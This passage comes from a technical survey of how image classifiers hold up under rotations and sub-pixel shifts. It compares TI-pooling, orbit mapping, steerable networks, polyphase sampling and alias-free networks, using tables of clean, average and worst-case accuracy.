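| TI-pooling, random rotations | 91.40 | 84.65 | 67.28 | 26.4 |
| Spatial Transformer | 83.74 | 78.86 | 54.03 | 35.5 |
| Equivariant Transformer | 84.39 | 80.30 | 64.08 | 24.1 |
| Augerino | 83.68 | 82.27 | 60.36 | 27.9 |
| Adversarial training | 69.32 | 68.54 | 50.21 | 27.6 |
| Adversarial training, clean images added | 91.15 | 68.37 | 17.15 | 81.2 |
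| Adversarial training, KL penalty | 72.28 | 70.29 | 51.05 | 29.4 |
| Adversarial training, squared-distance penalty | 71.25 | 70.30 | 52.29 | 26.6 |

Augerino learns from the training data how widely to rotate the images, and here it combined four randomly transformed copies of each image.

The TI-pooling network trained without rotations gives the most direct evidence about intermediate angles. Its exact symmetry keeps its accuracy at 93.56% after any number of quarter turns, so all further losses occur at the angles in between. Of the images it classified correctly when upright, it misclassified 78% at one or more of those intermediate angles. Its average accuracy must also have fallen steeply between quarter turns. If accuracy fell linearly from 93.56% at each quarter turn, it would have to reach about 39% at the midpoint to produce the measured average of 66.46%.

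Training on random rotations raised worst-case accuracy by 43 points for the ordinary network and 47 points for the TI-pooling network. Pooling added 19 points without rotation training and 23 points with it. Pooling therefore contributed less than the training, but the two together did much better than either alone. Among the networks trained on random rotations, pooling raised average accuracy by only 9 points, so the average understates its worst-case benefit.

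The symmetry also appears to reduce how much clean accuracy is lost through rotation training. Training with random rotations lowered clean accuracy by 8.4 points for the ordinary network and by 2.2 points for TI-pooling. However, much of the ordinary network's drop came from how the experimenters rotated the training images. When they rotated only some of the images in each batch and mixed three kinds of interpolation, its clean accuracy was 92.42%. Its worst-case accuracy was 48.07%, still 19 points below that of TI-pooling with the simpler rotation training.

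### Architecture against adversarial training

This ranking reverses the one from the small-angle tests, where ordinary networks trained with an invariance penalty had the highest worst-case accuracy. Over the full circle, the two penalised networks reached 51% and 52%, about 15 points below TI-pooling with random rotations.

The wider range of angles probably explains part of the reversal. Gandikota and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, searched for a damaging rotation of each training image by drawing ten angles at random. Ten angles are 36 degrees apart on average over a full circle, compared with 6 degrees over a range of 30 degrees either way, so the full-circle search is more likely to miss the angles that cause errors. Unlike the narrower range, a full circle also includes rotations 90 degrees apart, for which exact quarter-turn symmetry guarantees the same prediction.

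But the adversarially trained networks may not be the best that such training can produce. Their clean accuracy was only about 70%, while the penalised networks in the small-angle tests stayed near 90%. Adding the loss on unrotated images restored clean accuracy to 91.15% but reduced worst-case accuracy to 17.15%. A longer search for each image or a larger network might have avoided this trade-off, and TI-pooling with a penalty might have done better still, but the experiments tested none of these.

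### Skin lesions and birds

The other two photograph collections are HAM10000, with close-ups of skin lesions, and CUB-200, with birds of 200 species. Gandikota and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet on each collection. The table gives clean, average and worst-case accuracy in percent.

| Network and training | HAM10000, clean | Average | Worst case | CUB-200, clean | Average | Worst case |
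|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.82 | 91.73 | 82.52 | 77.41 | 53.45 | 8.07 |
| Random rotations | 93.30 | 90.81 | 82.30 | 69.89 | 70.12 | 41.01 |
| Adversarial training | 92.28 | 91.87 | 85.04 | 64.54 | 64.07 | 42.82 |
| Equivariant Transformer | 92.47 | 90.85 | 84.32 | 64.14 | 66.95 | 52.85 |
| TI-pooling | 93.19 | 91.87 | 88.16 | 76.80 | 74.90 | 59.04 |
| TI-pooling, random rotations | 93.39 | 91.87 | 88.12 | 73.47 | 74.71 | 62.82 |

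Skin lesions have no upright direction, so the standard training set already contained them at every orientation. Random rotations did not improve worst-case accuracy on HAM10000, but pooling added 5.6 points, or about 62 of the 1,103 validation images. The average accuracies of all six networks were within about a point of each other, so they show almost none of the benefit of pooling.

On CUB-200, TI-pooling without rotation training reached 59.04% accuracy, 18 points more than the ordinary network trained on random rotations. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network did better. Of the images it classified correctly when upright, the TI-pooling network remained correct at every angle for 77% on CUB-200 and 22% on CIFAR-10. Resolution is one likely reason, because the bird images are 224 pixels wide and lose less detail to interpolation than CIFAR-10's 32-pixel images. Another is that ImageNet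 pretraining may make the network's scores change more gradually as an image rotates. The comparison cannot separate these causes, but it suggests that CIFAR-10 is an especially hard case for networks that rely on built-in symmetry without rotation training.

### Rotating every image to a standard pose

Gandikota and colleagues wanted to cover the intermediate angles as well, so they undid the rotation before classification, an approach called canonicalisation. Their version, orbit mapping, selects one image from each orbit of the continuous rotations and passes only that image to the network. Two rotated copies of a photograph belong to the same orbit, so the network should receive the same image for both.

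The program selects the picture by its mean gradient. At each point of an image, the gradient is an arrow pointing in the direction in which brightness rises fastest. Averaging these arrows over circles around the centre gives a single arrow, v(x). Rotating the image rotates every arrow and maps each circle onto itself, so

v(R_θ x) = R_θ v(x).

Let α(x) be the angle between v(x) and the upward direction. The program turns the image back by that angle, which gives the picture R_{−α(x)} x. For a copy that an attacker has rotated by θ, the angle is α(x) + θ, and the result is

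R_{−α(x)−θ} R_θ x = R_{−α(x)} x.

For example, if the mean gradient of a photograph points 20 degrees from upward, the program rotates it back by 20 degrees. If an attacker first rotates the photograph by 30 degrees, the program rotates it back by 50 degrees and produces the same picture.

On a continuous plane this is exact whenever v(x) is not zero. On a pixel grid, interpolation changes the brightness values, so the mean gradient no longer turns by exactly the attacker's angle. The resulting error in the estimated direction is larger when the gradient is short. A sideways error of 0.1 changes the direction by about 6 degrees if the mean gradient has length 1, and by 45 degrees if it has length 0.1. The image that reaches the network has also been interpolated twice, once in the attack and once in the correction.

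To reduce the errors, Gandikota and colleagues blurred the image before measuring its direction and averaged the gradient over two circles, one near the centre and one near the edge. They then rotated CIFAR-10 images in one-degree steps and measured how much the orientation of the corrected image varied. The standard deviation was below 4 degrees for over 44% of the images and below 10 degrees for over 78%. The method was less stable when they estimated the gradient from the difference between each pixel and the next, because that filter's output is inconsistent even under quarter turns.

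Some of the instability would remain even with perfect resolution. If a photograph's mean gradient is zero, brightening it faintly towards the top makes the mean gradient point up, while brightening it faintly towards the bottom makes it point down. The program would therefore turn two almost identical photographs to opposite orientations. Orbit mapping was fairly robust to small amounts of random noise, but an attacker could choose a pattern that causes this kind of change.

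Later theory shows that the problem extends beyond mean gradients. *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (2024) proves that no continuous canonicalisation exists for rotations of sets of n points in d dimensions when n is at least d. It proposes taking a weighted average over several poses. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) lets the choice of pose depend on both the network and the input, which also solves the continuity problem. Its experiments include molecules, proteins and point clouds. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) accordingly claims exactness only when the standard pose is well defined.

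Another approach trains a network to find the standard pose. *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) restricts this to a finite set of rotations. In earlier experiments, steerable networks had limited success learning the pose for continuous rotations. Finer angles also bring artefacts at the corners of the image.

### What orbit mapping adds

Despite its instability, orbit mapping raised worst-case accuracy in every comparison where the experimenters used it in both training and testing. The table gives worst-case accuracy in percent, without and with the mapping.

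| Network and training | CIFAR-10, without | With | HAM10000, without | With | CUB-200, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.31 | 68.60 | 82.52 | 87.96 | 8.07 | 58.80 |
| Random rotations | 44.71 | 71.09 | 82.30 | 88.55 | 41.01 | 57.54 |
| TI-pooling | 20.22 | 76.26 | 88.16 | 89.81 | 59.04 | 69.19 |
| TI-pooling, random rotations | 67.28 | 80.07 | 88.12 | 89.30 | 62.82 | 67.78 |

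With orbit mapping, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network trained without random rotations did slightly better than TI-pooling with rotation training, using about a quarter of the computation. The mapping added half a second to an 18-second training epoch, while adversarial training took 72 seconds. However, clean accuracy fell from 93.98% to 87.99% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.41% to 71.19% on CUB-200. Orienting images by their mean gradient leaves different cars at different angles, so the network loses the advantage of seeing most of them upright. On skin lesions, clean accuracy fell by only half a point.

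Applying the mapping only at test time worked less well. For the CIFAR-10 network trained on random rotations, it raised worst-case accuracy from 44.71% to 52.18% but lowered clean accuracy by 6 points and average accuracy by almost 7. This may be because the network had never learned to handle images that had been interpolated twice.

An experiment with point clouds suggests how much of the remaining weakness is due to pixels. A point cloud describes a three-dimensional object as a list of coordinates, which a program can rotate without interpolation. Gandikota and colleagues aligned each cloud with its principal axes, the directions in which its points are most spread out, and classified it with the PointNet network. Clean, average and worst-case accuracy over 256 rotations were all 75.36%. Without alignment or rotation training, PointNet's accuracy fell from 85.31% on unrotated clouds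 to 0.26% in the worst case. On CIFAR-10, the mapped ordinary network's worst-case accuracy was still 19 points below its clean accuracy.

### Steerable networks with 4 and 16 orientations

The only steerable networks in this study classified rotated MNIST digits. Gandikota and colleagues used the public code of Weiler and Cesa to train one network with 4 orientations and one with 16. Both networks had rotation and mirror symmetry up to the third layer and only rotation symmetry after that. The table gives results in percent for every combination they tested.

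| Extra random rotations | Orbit mapping | C_4, clean | Average | Worst case | C_16, clean | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 98.73 | 98.61 | 96.84 | 99.16 | 99.02 | 98.19 |
| No | Yes | 98.86 | 98.74 | 98.31 | 99.21 | 99.11 | 98.82 |
| Yes | No | 99.19 | 99.11 | 98.39 | 99.31 | 99.27 | 98.89 |
| Yes | Yes | 98.99 | 98.90 | 98.60 | 99.28 | 99.23 | 99.04 |

The rotated MNIST training digits already come at random angles, so even the networks in the first row had trained on rotated images. This partly explains why the C_4 network scored 96.84% in the worst case, while TI-pooling with the same rotation symmetry scored 20.22% on upright CIFAR-10 photographs. TI-pooling with rotation training, which scored 67.28%, is a closer comparison, though the digits are also much easier to tell apart than the photographs. The mean test error from earlier benchmarks was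 consistent with a worst-case accuracy anywhere from 8% to 99% for a C_4 network, and these results are near the top of that range.

Increasing the number of orientations from 4 to 16 reduced the worst-case error from 3.16% to 1.81% without extra rotations, and from 1.61% to 1.11% with them. These differences are several times larger than the variation between runs. The two networks have nearly the same number of learned weights, but the C_16 network computes more response maps and took 42 seconds per epoch, compared with 4.5 for the C_4 network.

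Extra random rotations helped the C_4 network about as much as additional orientations did, bringing it to 98.39%, compared with 98.19% for the C_16 network without extra rotations. Orbit mapping alone brought the C_4 network to 98.31%. Adding orbit mapping to the extra rotations gave both networks their highest worst-case accuracy but slightly reduced their clean and average accuracy, which Gandikota and colleagues attribute to double interpolation.

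The experiment had no ordinary network for comparison, so it cannot show how much of the robustness comes from the equivariant design. It also does not show how steerable networks would perform on photographs, where TI-pooling lost most of its accuracy at angles between quarter turns.

### Interpolation as part of the attack

An attacker who rotates an image also has to choose how to fill in the new pixels. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest original pixel and leaves jagged edges. Bilinear interpolation blurs the image, while bicubic interpolation combines sixteen pixels and keeps it sharper. Gandikota and colleagues repeated the full-circle test on CIFAR-10 with all three methods. The table gives worst-case accuracy in percent.

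| Network and training | Nearest neighbour | Bilinear | Bicubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.79 | 1.31 | 2.22 |
| Random rotations | 45.50 | 44.71 | 50.50 |
| Adversarial training | 36.95 | 50.21 | 49.73 |
| Equivariant Transformer | 59.40 | 64.08 | 68.75 |
| TI-pooling | 3.14 | 20.22 | 27.88 |
| TI-pooling, random rotations | 66.52 | 67.28 | 72.35 |
| Standard, orbit mapping | 34.57 | 68.60 | 74.49 |
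| TI-pooling, orbit mapping | 42.01 | 76.26 | 81.46 |
| TI-pooling, random rotations, orbit mapping | 74.51 | 80.07 | 83.76 |

For TI-pooling without rotation training, worst-case accuracy over the same angles ranged from 3.14% to 28% depending on the interpolation method, so an attacker who can use all three methods would reduce it to 3.14% or less. Orbit mapping alone was also much weaker against nearest-neighbour interpolation.

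The networks were more robust to the kind of interpolation used in training. The random training rotations used nearest-neighbour interpolation, and networks trained on them lost little or no accuracy when the attack used it too. Adversarial training used bilinear interpolation, and its worst-case accuracy fell by 13 points when the attack switched to nearest neighbour. Training with a mix of all three kinds, combined with TI-pooling and orbit mapping, gave worst-case accuracies of 70.18%, 82.71% and 84.26%. The last two are the highest in the CIFAR-10 tests for those kinds of interpolation.

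Higher resolution removed only part of the sensitivity to interpolation method. On CUB-200, bilinear and bicubic attacks gave nearly the same accuracy (59.04% and 59.50% for TI-pooling), but nearest-neighbour interpolation reduced TI-pooling's accuracy to 36.06%.

Some of the failures measured at intermediate angles occur on images that interpolation has degraded. *Harmformer* (2024), which combines harmonic filters with a transformer, is a useful check because it is designed to be equivariant to rotation by any angle. Trained on sharp upright digits and tested on rotated ones, it was most accurate at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, where rotation needs no interpolation. Edixhoven and colleagues also found that nearest-neighbour interpolation affected their networks, and used bilinear interpolation for all their rotations.

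Gandikota and colleagues point out that a camera photographing a tilted object records the scene on the pixel grid only once. The photograph has no artefacts from a second interpolation, so their test may overstate the danger from real tilted objects. An attacker who edits image files, however, can choose the interpolation method as part of the attack.

### Rotations between one-degree steps

The one-degree grid can still miss errors between whole degrees. No angle is more than half a degree from a tested one, so an image is classified correctly at every angle if its score gap exceeds K/2 at every tested angle, where K is again the most that the gap can change per degree. Gandikota and colleagues report neither the gaps nor K.

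Rotating an image by one degree moves the middle of its edge by 0.28 pixels in a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image, but by almost 2 pixels in a 224-pixel-wide CUB-200 image, so one-degree steps are coarser for CUB-200. Under nearest-neighbour interpolation, the image also changes in jumps as it rotates. A one-degree rotation changes the source of roughly a quarter of the pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, and these changes happen at many different angles within that degree, so the test skips many of the images an attacker could produce.

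Symmetry makes the one-degree grid effectively finer for some networks. An exactly C_16-invariant network gives the same output when an image is rotated by any multiple of 22.5 degrees, so only the remainder after dividing the angle by 22.5 matters. Whole-degree angles give 45 different remainders, spaced half a degree apart. A C_16 network is not exactly invariant on pixels, so this holds only approximately.

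The amount of error that one-degree steps miss is uncertain. When Yang and colleagues tried a finer grid, worst-case accuracy fell by one or two points. A similar drop would not change the main differences on CIFAR-10, but it would exceed most of the differences between the steerable networks on digits. The full-circle test also rotates images only about their centre. Adding shifts would probably reduce accuracy further, as it did in the small-angle tests.

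### Angle-by-angle tests since 2022

Most later measurements of equivariant networks around the circle report averages or feature errors. *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* measured equivariance error every 5 degrees and found much larger errors for one common way of building steerable filters than for filters built by interpolation. In *GMR-Conv*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared several established designs with their own, whose filters consist of smooth rings around a centre and so barely change when rotated. They trained all the networks without rotations and reported the accuracies below, in percent.

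| Network | CIFAR-10, upright | Rotated, average | Mirrored | Tissue images, upright | Rotated, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 87.7 | 38.4 | 64.2 | 93.7 | 87.3 |
| Oriented Response Network | 88.0 | 38.4 | 61.4 | 90.9 | 91.0 |
| G-CNN | 94.1 | 40.3 | 62.5 | 93.7 | 90.8 |
| Harmonic Network | 86.6 | 41.2 | 61.0 | 89.1 | 88.7 |
| E(2) steerable network | 94.4 | 62.3 | 84.9 | 93.8 | 92.5 |
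| GMR-Conv | 88.9 | 75.8 | 88.6 | 95.6 | 95.2 |

The G-CNN averaged 40.3% on rotated CIFAR-10 images, far below the 66.46% that TI-pooling reached with exact quarter-turn symmetry. Du and colleagues describe the G-CNN as rotating and reflecting its filters, but its accuracy fell from 94.1% on the original images to 62.5% on mirrored ones. An exactly p4m-invariant network would have scored the same on both. Their version evidently did not preserve the symmetry all the way to the output, perhaps because of the downsampling problem that Edixhoven and colleagues described two years earlier. This may explain the low average, which is therefore weak evidence about what exact symmetry can do.

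Du and colleagues attribute most of the losses under rotation to angles that are not multiples of 90 degrees. To make their own network more consistent at those angles, they set the corners of each square filter to zero so that it is closer to a circle. Worst-case accuracy cannot exceed average accuracy over the same rotations, so on CIFAR-10 it is at most 62.3% for the E(2) steerable network and 75.8% for GMR-Conv.

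## Sub-pixel shifts and networks built to be exact between pixels

None of the rotation-equivariant networks attacked on photographs had a guarantee for angles between those in its group. Such a guarantee is easier to seek for translation. A whole-pixel shift is like a quarter turn, because both only rearrange pixel values, and a half-pixel shift is like a rotation by an intermediate angle.

### How stride breaks invariance to one-pixel shifts

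Convolutions are equivariant to whole-pixel shifts, but layers with a stride, or step size, of more than one pixel usually are not. An example from *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) applies max-pooling with windows of two and a stride of two to a row of eight numbers. Shifting the row one place to the left, with the first number reappearing at the right end, changes the result:

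```
original    0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1   gives   0 1 0 1
shifted     0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0   gives   1 1 1 1
```

The windows fit the row without a remainder, so the layer meets Edixhoven and colleagues' condition for exact equivariance to quarter turns. A one-pixel shift still doubles the average of the output from 0.5 to 1, so averaging over all positions at the end of the network doesn't make it invariant to the shift. A network that halves the resolution of its feature maps three times is exactly invariant only to shifts by multiples of 8 pixels.

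*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) measured the effect by consistency, the share of images whose predicted label stays the same after a random shift. Consistency is an average-case measure and ignores whether the label is correct. An 18-layer residual network trained without shifts had a consistency of 90.9% on CIFAR-10 for shifts of up to 3 pixels, and 80.4% on ImageNet for shifts of up to 32 pixels.

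Their remedy, adaptive polyphase sampling, uses the fact that the pooling layer performs two operations. It takes the maximum of every neighbouring pair, then discards every other result. The values in odd and even positions form two candidate outputs, called polyphase components:

```
            all maxima          odd places   even places
original    0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1     0 1 0 1      1 1 1 1
shifted     1 1 1 0 1 1 1 0     1 1 1 1      1 0 1 0
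```

The shift swaps the two components and moves one of them along. An ordinary layer always keeps the odd places, while the polyphase layer keeps the component with the larger sum of squares, which is 1 1 1 1 in both cases. An image with a stride of two has four components. The selected component may be displaced by an amount that depends on which one the layer picks, so the layer is not equivariant in the usual sense, as *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) points out. This displacement does not affect a classifier that averages over positions at the end.

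With this layer, consistency was 100% on both datasets, and on CIFAR-10 it was 100% even before training. Accuracy on unshifted images rose from 92.0% to 94.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 64.9% to 67.1% on ImageNet. The only failures were in variants that also blurred the feature maps, where two components had equal sums of squares for at most 10 of the 50,000 ImageNet images.

The polyphase network also stayed exactly shift-invariant on unfamiliar images. When Chaman and Dokmanić turned the CIFAR-10 test images upside down, its consistency stayed at 100%, while that of a network trained on random shifts fell from 97.8% to 84.9%. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) later replaced the largest-sum rule with a learned one, and *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) extended the method to networks with complex-valued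 features.

### Why half-pixel shifts still fail

A half-pixel shift needs values that are not in the image. The standard definition treats the pixels as samples of a continuous picture with no frequencies too high for the pixel grid to represent. Only one such picture fits the samples, so we can shift it by any distance and sample it again. The new samples are not a rearrangement of the old ones, so polyphase sampling has no matching component to select.

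Blurring before downsampling, the remedy proposed in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, encounters the same difficulty even with whole-pixel shifts. A one-pixel shift before a stride-two layer is a half-step shift after it. If the blur removes every wave too fast for the coarser grid, the two possible outputs are samples of the same continuous signal taken half a step apart, and they have the same average. The next nonlinearity undoes this. Suppose the signal is a wave that repeats every four samples, and the nonlinearity sets negative values to zero:

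| | Samples | Average after setting negatives to zero | Average after squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Half a step later | 0.71, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71 | 0.35 | 0.5 |

Cutting off the negative half of a wave leaves a sharp corner, which contains arbitrarily high frequencies. No grid is fine enough to represent them all, so the result depends on where the samples fall. This is why Chaman and Dokmanić's best blurred 18-layer network reached only 98.2% consistency on CIFAR-10. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) found that on images unlike the training data, a one-pixel shift could change a blurred network's label up to 20% of the time.

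Squaring keeps the averages equal in this example. Chaman and Dokmanić state a theorem that raising properly filtered samples to any whole-number power does the same, but this is true for squares and not for cubes. The samples 1, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, 0.5, −1 come from the same wave half a step apart, yet their cubes average 0.25 and −0.25. Squaring a second time can also make the averages differ. The squared samples in the table are 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, and squaring them again gives averages of 0.5 and 0.25. The network therefore has to deal with the new frequencies before the next layer.

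### Polynomial activations between two filters

Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, built a network that does this at every layer. They replaced the usual nonlinearity with a polynomial,

a₀ + a₁x + a₂x²,

whose coefficients the network learns separately for each channel. A polynomial of degree d multiplies the highest frequency by at most d, so a finite increase in resolution is enough to contain it. Each activation has four steps:

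1. Resample the feature map on a grid (d + 1)/2 times finer.
2. Apply the polynomial to each value.
3. Remove every frequency that the original grid cannot represent.
4. Return to the original grid.

A map 32 samples wide can hold waves of up to 16 cycles, and squaring doubles this to 32. A grid of 48 samples can hold only 24 cycles, so a wave of c cycles, with c between 24 and 32, appears at a false frequency of 48 − c cycles. These false frequencies lie between 16 and 24 cycles, and step 3 removes everything in that range. A grid 1.5 times finer is therefore enough. In the wave example, the procedure gives 0.5 at every position for both sets of samples.

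Michaeli and colleagues also had to change other layers of their network, which they based on ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network that had reached state-of-the-art accuracy. They put an ideal filter, which deletes all frequencies above a limit and leaves the rest untouched, before every downsampling step. ConvNeXt rescales the features at each pixel by their own spread, which acts as another nonlinearity, so they used one scale for the whole layer instead. Their convolutions wrap around the edges of the image.

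Each layer then commutes with fractional shifts. At the end, the network averages each feature map over all positions, and this average doesn't change when the underlying continuous signal moves. The output is therefore the same for every shift, up to rounding error. With the rest of the design already in place, adding upsampling around the activations raised consistency from 97.0% to 100% under both whole-pixel and half-pixel shifts.

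### Worst-case accuracy under whole and fractional shifts

Michaeli and colleagues then searched three grids for the worst shift of each ImageNet test image. The whole-pixel grid had 31 steps along each axis, and the half-pixel grid covered the same range in 63 steps. The fractional grid stayed within one pixel but included every fraction with a denominator of up to 12, which makes 46 × 46 = 2,116 shifts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

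| Network | Unshifted | Worst case, whole pixels | Worst case, half pixels | Worst case, fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 82.12 | 76.63 | 73.65 | 77.82 |
| ConvNeXt, polyphase sampling | 82.11 | 82.11 | 79.68 | 76.31 |
| Alias-free ConvNeXt | 81.04 | 81.04 | 81.04 | 81.04 |

The proof for the alias-free network covers every circular shift, so its worst-case accuracy under these shifts equals its 81.04% accuracy on unshifted images, and a finer search could not lower it.

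The polyphase network lost no accuracy on the whole-pixel grid but did worse than the ordinary network on the fractional grid, where the attack success rate was 7.1%, compared with 5.2% for the ordinary network. Exact symmetry under whole-pixel shifts thus gave no protection against fractional shifts, just as exact symmetry under quarter turns gave none against small rotations. The difference doesn't prove that polyphase sampling does harm, since Michaeli and colleagues don't report variation between training runs.

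The half-pixel grid makes polyphase sampling look better than it is. Any two half-pixel shifts along an axis differ by a whole number of pixels, so a network with whole-pixel invariance gives the same output for both. The 3,969 shifts on that grid therefore amount to only four different inputs for such a network. On the fractional grid, all 2,116 shifts can give different results.

The advantage of a built-in guarantee grew on corrupted images. On ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions to ImageNet photographs, networks without the guarantee lost about 5% of their accuracy from fractional shifts at mild corruption levels and up to 23% at the most severe level. The alias-free network again lost no accuracy from the shifts.

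The guarantee lowered clean accuracy by 1.08 points, and Michaeli and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the new normalisation layer. Training took 418 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 84 for ConvNeXt and 93 for the polyphase version. Classifying an image took 9.16 milliseconds instead of 1.39. They expect a more efficient implementation to shorten the training time considerably. The guarantee does not cover pixel noise, and earlier work found that invariance to circular shifts can reduce robustness to other attacks.

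### Cropping, padding and real cameras

The proof requires circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. It also assumes that the image contains no frequencies too high for the grid and that the attacker interpolates with the ideal formula. A camera lens removes high frequencies before the light reaches the sensor, as Michaeli and colleagues note, but the camera's later processing can violate the assumption about frequencies. Circular shifts are realistic only in special cases, such as panoramas or an object on a uniform background. When a camera turns slightly, part of the scene leaves the picture and a new part enters, and no architecture can guarantee the right label if the object itself leaves.

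The alias-free network was also more robust than the others under more ordinary shifts, but without a guarantee. Michaeli and colleagues added a black border 8 pixels wide around the images and shifted them by up to 8 pixels with bilinear interpolation, as Engstrom and colleagues had done in their border experiments. On the finest grid, the alias-free network's worst-case accuracy was more than 4 points above the others'. When they instead moved the cropping window over a larger photograph by up to 10 pixels, the alias-free network led the ordinary network by 2.9 points and the polyphase network by 2.

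Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, repeated the cropping test with models trained on far more data, including DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images. They used 1,000 ImageNet images and counted those whose predicted label stayed the same under every allowed shift, whether or not it was correct. All figures are in percent.

| Network | Accuracy | Label unchanged, 1 pixel | Label unchanged, 9 pixels |
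|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, small | 78.29 | 89.79 | 75.18 |
| ConvNeXt, large | 83.47 | 94.35 | 85.65 |
| DINOv2 | 84.11 | 93.45 | 84.16 |
| Alias-free ConvNeXt | 74.91 | 97.28 | 87.67 |
| DINOv2, crop selection | 82.43 | 98.78 | 89.45 |

One-pixel shifts changed the alias-free network's label for 2.7% of the images, about a quarter of the rate for the small ConvNeXt, but an unchanged label can still be wrong. DINOv2 had an accuracy of 84.11% without shifts, and one-pixel shifts changed its label for 6.55% of the images. If both figures come from the same images, DINOv2 labels at least 84.11 − 6.55 = 77.6% of them correctly under every one-pixel shift, which is higher than the alias-free network's accuracy without any shift.

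Shifman and Weiss's own method, crop selection, resembles the orbit mapping used for rotations. It scores every possible crop of the image with a fixed formula and classifies only the highest-scoring one. It works with existing networks without retraining. When the camera moves by a whole pixel, most crops remain available, so the method usually selects the same one. A fractional shift, however, alters the pixel values in every crop and can change which one scores highest.

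### Alias-free transformers

*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) extended the design to image transformers, which use attention to mix information between image patches. Standard attention responds differently when a shift changes what each patch contains. The paper's variant compares whole feature channels by multiplying their values position by position and summing the products. A circular shift moves both channels together, so the sum stays the same even for fractional shifts.

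Polynomial activations worked badly here. In a small model they reduced accuracy from 70.4% to 65.8%, so Michaeli and Soudry kept the usual smooth activation and only filtered around it. That gives up the exact guarantee. The loss in robustness was slight, as the worst-case results for a larger model show, in percent:

| Transformer | Unshifted | Worst case, whole pixels | Worst case, half pixels |
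|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0 | 70.9 | 71.3 |
| Polyphase sampling | 81.3 | 81.3 | 78.2 |
| Alias-free | 81.8 | 81.3 | 81.1 |

These shifts were circular, up to 6 pixels in either direction on the whole-pixel grid and up to 3 on the half-pixel grid. The alias-free model was also the most robust of those tested to moved crops and bilinear sub-pixel shifts. It took 487 hours to train, seven times as long as the ordinary model. Recent proposals for convolutional networks include *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026).

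### Why the construction does not carry over to rotation

The alias-free design depends on the fact that shifting an image moves each wave in it without changing the wave's frequency or direction, so a wave that the grid can represent remains representable. Rotation changes the direction, and a square grid can represent higher-frequency waves along its diagonals than along its rows. For example, a 32×32 map can represent a wave with 15 cycles across and 15 down, or 21.2 cycles per 32 pixels along the diagonal. After a 45-degree rotation, all 21.2 cycles run across the map, where the limit is 16, so it appears as a wave of 10.8 cycles.

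A designer could avoid this by keeping only frequencies within a circle, which would discard about a fifth of those the grid can hold. But the filters of Michaeli and colleagues treat rows and columns separately, so they keep a square of frequencies. Even with a circular filter, two other obstacles would remain.

One obstacle to exact rotation is the edge of the image. Wrapping the edges around is equivalent to tiling the plane with copies of the image, and after a shift this pattern still repeats along the rows and columns of the grid. A 10-degree rotation tilts the pattern so that it no longer does, and the program can't compute the result exactly by adjusting the waves it has stored, as it can for a shift.

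The other obstacle is that a group convolution has only a finite number of orientations. A network with 16 orientations samples the angle at 16 points, and a nonlinearity can create variation between those points that 16 values cannot represent. Polynomials can help with this too, and Michaeli and colleagues cite 2021 work by Franzen and Wand that used them to improve rotation equivariance. *Group Downsampling with Equivariant Anti-aliasing* proves conditions under which the values at some elements of a finite group, such as four of eight orientations, are enough to reconstruct the rest. Its guarantee does not cover angles between the group's orientations.

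## Rotation training and the loss of L-infinity robustness

Engstrom and colleagues' grid search showed that a network robust to small pixel changes is not necessarily robust to rotation. *You can't have it all* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2020) claimed that increasing either kind of robustness reduces the other, whether or not the network has built-in rotation symmetry. A revised version, *Can we have it all?* (NeurIPS 2021), added a training method meant to balance the two.

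Their experiments show that networks trained on wider rotations are less resistant to pixel noise. It is much less clear that rotation invariance itself causes this, and their theorem does not prove that it does.

### Matched networks and widening rotations

Kamath and colleagues trained ordinary networks and p4 versions of them on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes). They used a small network with four convolutional layers for MNIST and an 18-layer residual network for the other three datasets. For the two CIFAR sets they also used VGG16, an older 16-layer design.

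The two MNIST networks have the same number of filters, with 10 in each of the first two layers and 20 in each of the next two. The p4 network uses each filter in four orientations, so it has four times as many response maps and nearly four times as many weights. Dumont and colleagues had instead matched the number of parameters.

The supplement to *Can we have it all?* also lists no pooling over the four orientations in the MNIST p4 network. The feature maps go straight into a fully connected layer with a separate weight for every position and orientation, so the architecture doesn't force the output to stay the same under a quarter turn. The convolutions are equivariant, but any invariance at the output has to come from training.

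For each architecture, the experimenters trained seven networks on randomly rotated images, each with a different maximum rotation in either direction: 0, 30, 60, 90, 120, 150 or 180 degrees. They computed the rotated pixels by nearest-neighbour interpolation and filled the empty corners with black. They also trained further series with random shifts, or with shifts and rotations together.

They then plotted two curves for each network. One shows the rate of invariance, the share of test images whose predicted label stays the same after a random rotation of up to θ degrees. The other shows the share whose label stays the same under PGD as ε grows. PGD started from a random point and took 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST and 10 steps of 2/255 on the other datasets, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

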